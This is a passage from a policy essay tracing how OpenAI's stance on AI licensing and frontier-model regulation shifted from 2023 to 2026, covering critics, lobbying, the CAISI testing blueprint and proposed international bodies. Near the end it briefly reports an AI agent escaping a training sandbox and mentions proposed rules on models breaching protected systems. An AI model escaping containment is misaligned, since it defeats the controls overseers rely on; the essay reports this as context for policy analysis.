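Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing wouldn't work. Malicious developers could ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and do so more intrusively as training got cheaper. They say licensing only the most powerful models is "perhaps" more feasible, but argue that it would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

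A few years could be very valuable if governments used the time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues accept that their proposals rely partly on frontier training remaining expensive. If millions of people could train frontier models, they write, regulators might have to put more effort into controlling how the models are used and defending against dangerous uses. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and mostly disagree about whether a temporary barrier is worth its drawbacks.

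The harm would be largely to competition. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models, and that thousands of products would then share the same security flaws. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, a single mistake could shut a person out of every job. They also regard the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture in itself, because licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

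Licensing could be impossible to enforce and still crush competition if honest developers complied and reckless ones didn't, which would be the worst result. The risk of this depends largely on whether computing providers could block unlicensed training, the part of the plan that OpenAI explained least.

Anderljung and colleagues admit that licensing could concentrate power and that regulation can strengthen established firms. Their remedies include subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, rotating roles within the agency, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw. These are standard measures and probably not enough. Much of the expertise is in the companies that would need licences, and a waiting period makes it harder for an agency to recruit from them.

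Open-source developers have the more specific complaint that a licence requiring strong deployment safeguards could amount to a ban on open release, because they can't monitor a published model's users or take the model back. The exemption for smaller models might not fully protect them. Anderljung and colleagues point out that somebody could download an open model just below a compute threshold and train it further until it crossed the threshold. They therefore suggest minimal requirements for open models up to two orders of magnitude below it. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the requirements would reach down to 10^24, only about four times Falcon's compute.

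Other critics doubt that the familiar forms of licensing suit AI. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that simply copying the system for approving medicines would work badly for frontier models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects instead that licensing is "especially insufficient" if it covers only models above a certain scale. Licensing also carries legal risks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection but wouldn't rule out regulation, and that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model. An agency that can cancel a licence, as Altman wanted, would soon face that last problem.

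### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

Damaging evidence about OpenAI's motives came out on 20 June, between the NTIA comment and Makanju's interview. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time article based on European Commission documents, reported that the company had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a September 2022 white paper, OpenAI argued that the law shouldn't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment.

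Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but said no when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the white paper, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goals. Some of its requests were also reasonable, such as being able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. Any licensing agency would face the same problem of assessments delaying safety updates.

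Makanju led OpenAI's policy work in 2022, but Perrigo doesn't attribute the white paper to her. The paper's argument is consistent with what she said in 2023, since both times the company wanted strict rules to apply to something other than the products it was already selling. The motive could have been self-interest or an honest judgement that GPT-3 and GPT-4 weren't very dangerous. A licensing threshold just above GPT-4 would probably have applied to OpenAI's own next major model before almost anyone else's, which counts in the company's favour.

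## What changed between 2024 and 2026

After 2023 OpenAI gradually stopped asking for licences. By 2025 Altman was arguing against government approval, and in 2026 the company asked Congress to make safety tests compulsory. Makanju led OpenAI's policy work only until August 2024, so this history is mostly evidence about the company rather than about her.

### Makanju's last months as head of policy, and after

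In June 2024 Makanju told the Financial Times that OpenAI did not think it needed to "get in there and quash regulations". She explained, as quoted in Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, that the company's goal was for AGI to benefit all of humanity, not to maximise profit. Her team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35, with plans for 50 by the end of the year. OpenAI still spent far less than Meta on lobbying the US government in the first quarter of 2024 ($340,000 compared with $7.6 million).

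The remark describes OpenAI's motives but not which rules the company would accept. A company can oppose many specific rules without wanting to quash regulation, and OpenAI did oppose some. Computing reports that it objected to giving regulators access to pre-training data, the huge collections of text from which a model first learns. OpenAI argued that the data later used to fine-tune a model for specific tasks was a better guide to risk. Makanju's reason is also weaker since December 2024, when OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

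By August 2024, Chris Lehane had replaced Makanju as OpenAI's head of policy, and she became vice president of global impact. Lehane was a veteran of the Clinton White House who later ran political campaigns for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry. He advised Altman when OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, and joined the company early in 2024. A former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju's move was involuntary and her new role less prominent. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The claim comes from one anonymous source, who also thought the policy team had "gone too far off leash", so it deserves some caution.

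Makanju's best-documented later appearance is on the podcast episode *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think* (Bovell, 2025), dated 30 October 2025. It introduced her as vice president of global affairs, the title she had held before Lehane took over. The episode's description says she believes AI could be immensely beneficial but that this "won't happen by default", which is close to what she told Stanford Law School. It also mentions the risk of leaving whole countries behind, which fits her suggestion at Davos that countries adopting safety rules might get computing power in return.

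One podcast chapter has the heading "Why Governments Must Act Before a Crisis". The heading is the podcast's and does not identify a specific policy, since acting before a crisis could mean passing a licensing law or training civil servants. It is unclear what post Makanju holds at the end of 2026, and she does not seem to have said anything prominent about licensing that year.

### OpenAI turns against government approval

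OpenAI's first big fight over an American safety law was about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, but not obtain licences, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and did not ask California to require permission, notification or testing. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

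Some of the company's staff disagreed. According to Lapowsky, several longtime employees thought the bill was fairly light, and a group of them signed an open letter supporting it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had told staff they were free to sign.

In March 2025 OpenAI answered the Trump administration's request for ideas on a national AI plan. It wanted developers and users to be free to direct its tools as they saw fit "in exchange for following clear, common-sense technical standards", and to be held accountable if they broke those standards. The proposal did not tie the standards to a licence. OpenAI framed much of its argument around competition with China, and cited R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a sign of how close the race had become.

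Altman was blunter two months later, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". In May 2023 he had told a different Senate committee that an agency should be able to take away a developer's licence. A person could consistently favour licences for a few extreme systems and oppose approval for everything else, but Altman's later statement made it hard for him to call for licensing again.

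OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) said that most developers, and almost all uses of AI "at around today's capability levels", should face minimal new regulation. For superintelligence, however, the company expected to need to work closely with government agencies in several countries.

This has the same structure as the May 2023 post, with light rules for existing models and special treatment for superintelligence, but the boundary has moved. Makanju had placed it at GPT-4, and OpenAI now placed it around the best models of late 2025, which were far stronger. One can defend the move on the principle of OpenAI's 2023 comment to the telecommunications agency, which exempted models no more capable than those already shown to be safe. But if nobody has to show that a model is safe, the exemption expands to cover each stronger model the company releases.

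### Compulsory tests, but no veto

In June 2026 OpenAI asked for much more in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and succeeded the AI Safety Institute, which Makanju had praised at Aspen.

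CAISI would test what a model can do, check how well its safeguards work, and recommend improvements. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The blueprint says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments", so it proposes compulsory testing with notification rather than licensing.

CAISI would have some power to delay a model, because the developer couldn't release it during testing. But OpenAI also wanted a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A deadline is reasonable, because a slow agency could otherwise effectively ban a model by delaying its test. But letting the developer go ahead by default is worrying, because any cut to CAISI's budget would then loosen the regulation of frontier AI without Congress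 voting on whether to loosen it.

OpenAI had dropped two other parts of the 2023 scheme. In its comment to the telecommunications agency, it had proposed that developers disclose large training runs in advance, whereas the blueprint's main test comes after training, before release. Periodic outside assessments, which would cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, partly fill this gap. OpenAI also no longer proposed licensing companies that rent out chips, and it discussed computing power mostly as an American advantage to protect with export controls.

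The rest of the blueprint is fairly demanding and includes annual independent audits, reports of serious safety incidents, whistleblower protections, and security rules for model weights. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. The next day, OpenAI (2026) repeated the request for required evaluations in its public policy agenda.

The blueprint's omission of a veto was a choice, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, chose differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, points out that Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. Anthropic's plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, which is much closer to what Altman had described to Senator Graham in 2023.

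Meanwhile, the US government was exercising some of these powers without any licensing law. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government had approved. A Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI's Astra model later went through a federal review, which counts as testing because it was voluntary. The GPT-5.6 arrangement is harder to classify because OpenAI didn't need a licence to build the models, but officials had a say in who got them first.

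In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare startups, as Makanju had wanted in 2023. He also wanted developers to be required to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model broke through its security and got into its protected systems during development or testing. This rule is sensible, but it applies after a breach, while a register of training runs warns officials beforehand.

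OpenAI's support for state laws deserves a little scepticism. Lehane lists SB 53, a 2025 California transparency law, among the bills the company has backed. He had earlier written that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill, a claim that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small non-profit that campaigned for it, said made him laugh out loud. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's lawyer for, among other things, communications about SB 53. The company called the subpoenas a routine part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

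Leading the Future, a political fund that has run attack ads against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, raises a similar question. Lapowsky reports that the group was formed with Lehane's input and money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. That may accurately describe who controls the fund, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill would probably still notice where the money came from.

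### The international authority returns in a weaker form

In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again compared AI oversight to the IAEA. In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He too said it could resemble the IAEA. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he thought it might begin by connecting CAISI with the AI safety institutes other countries were setting up.

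A network of institutes is a more practical starting point than the 2023 design, because some of the institutes exist. It is also much weaker, because it has only the powers its members' governments have given them, while the 2023 authority would have been able to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Lehane described the IAEA mainly as a body that sets safety standards, but the comparison was interesting in 2023 because of the IAEA's inspections.

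In a July article for the Financial Times, Altman proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Makanju had outlined nearly the same bargain at Davos two and a half years earlier. Nothing shows that Altman got the idea from her, and it is obvious to anyone who knows how the IAEA works. Altman wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories and guard against unsafe racing. SiliconANGLE observes that enforcement was the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

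In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism for making national and international standards compatible, along with common measurements and incident reports. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

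OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, is the closest to the 2023 post in ambition. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

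The 2023 post had suggested capping how much capability grows per year, without giving a unit. OpenAI now had a candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)**

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token number i before seeing it. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, meaning it was as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. At a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

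Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, so it is far more usable than "capability" in general. But it has clear weaknesses as a legal limit. The score depends on the test text, and it would be misleadingly low if that text got into a laboratory's training data. Giving a model better tools, or more time to work on a problem, can make it more dangerous without changing the score. The formula also includes no measure of human ability, so someone would have to decide what score corresponds to a given distance beyond it.

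Tying each step to safeguards is better than an annual cap, because safety research doesn't progress on a fixed schedule. But the 2023 authority would have had inspectors. According to Constantin, the new post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen if one didn't.

The 2023 post expressed doubt that anyone could prevent superintelligence. In the later post, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. Prevention would still be difficult, because a promise among the leading laboratories doesn't bind a developer who stays out of it.

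### Why OpenAI's position moved

The obvious explanation, Lehane's arrival, fits the timing of the 2024 retreat better than it fits the details. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took over policy. If so, the opposition began while Makanju still had the job, though this doesn't show that she favoured it. OpenAI has a reason to say this, and Lehane was already on the staff. But OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act in 2022, before he joined. Lehane then called for mandatory rules in 2026, so replacing Makanju with him can't explain both the retreat and the return.

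This explanation is more persuasive when applied to the people writing the policy rather than the people in charge. OpenAI's policy researchers probably supplied much of the licensing proposal in 2023. One of them, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, complaining that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". As researchers like him left, the idea had fewer defenders inside the company.

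Commercial interest best explains the details of the 2026 blueprint. A company with products to ship would want a test that can't block a release, a deadline that favours the developer, and one federal law in place of many state laws. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the change in OpenAI's position, because the company also had products to ship in 2023, when it asked for licences. The stakes did grow, particularly once OpenAI planned to become a for-profit business.

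The change of administration explains OpenAI's position in 2025 quite well. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rule on his first day in office, and OpenAI's submission two months later used the new government's language of freedom and competition with China. By 2026, OpenAI was disagreeing with the White House in public. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that it wanted civilian scientists to oversee safety testing after the administration had chosen the National Security Agency. It also kept asking for global governance, which White House officials had said they would reject, so it was not only trying to please the president. When Altman went to the UN in September, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported both his appeal for global cooperation and Trump's objection.

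OpenAI attributes the change to better models. Lehane wrote that the "recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to endorse some bills it had previously declined to support. There is good evidence for the jump. Eight days before he wrote this, OpenAI had designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The same month, an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it during training, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models at "a real competitive cost". Astra can't have prompted everything, since OpenAI was already asking for compulsory tests in May. But by then, Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had unsettled policy in Washington.

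Better models do not explain the retreat of 2024 and 2025, because capabilities were rising then too. They also make the lack of a veto harder to justify. In 2023 OpenAI was willing to let an agency refuse permission for a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, but it now proposes an agency that can only advise, even though it has a far more dangerous model. OpenAI partly addresses this in the blueprint by saying that CAISI must first build up its expertise and credibility, and could take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer. That is a fair reason not to give a new agency a veto immediately, but OpenAI did not say what would have to happen before CAISI got one.
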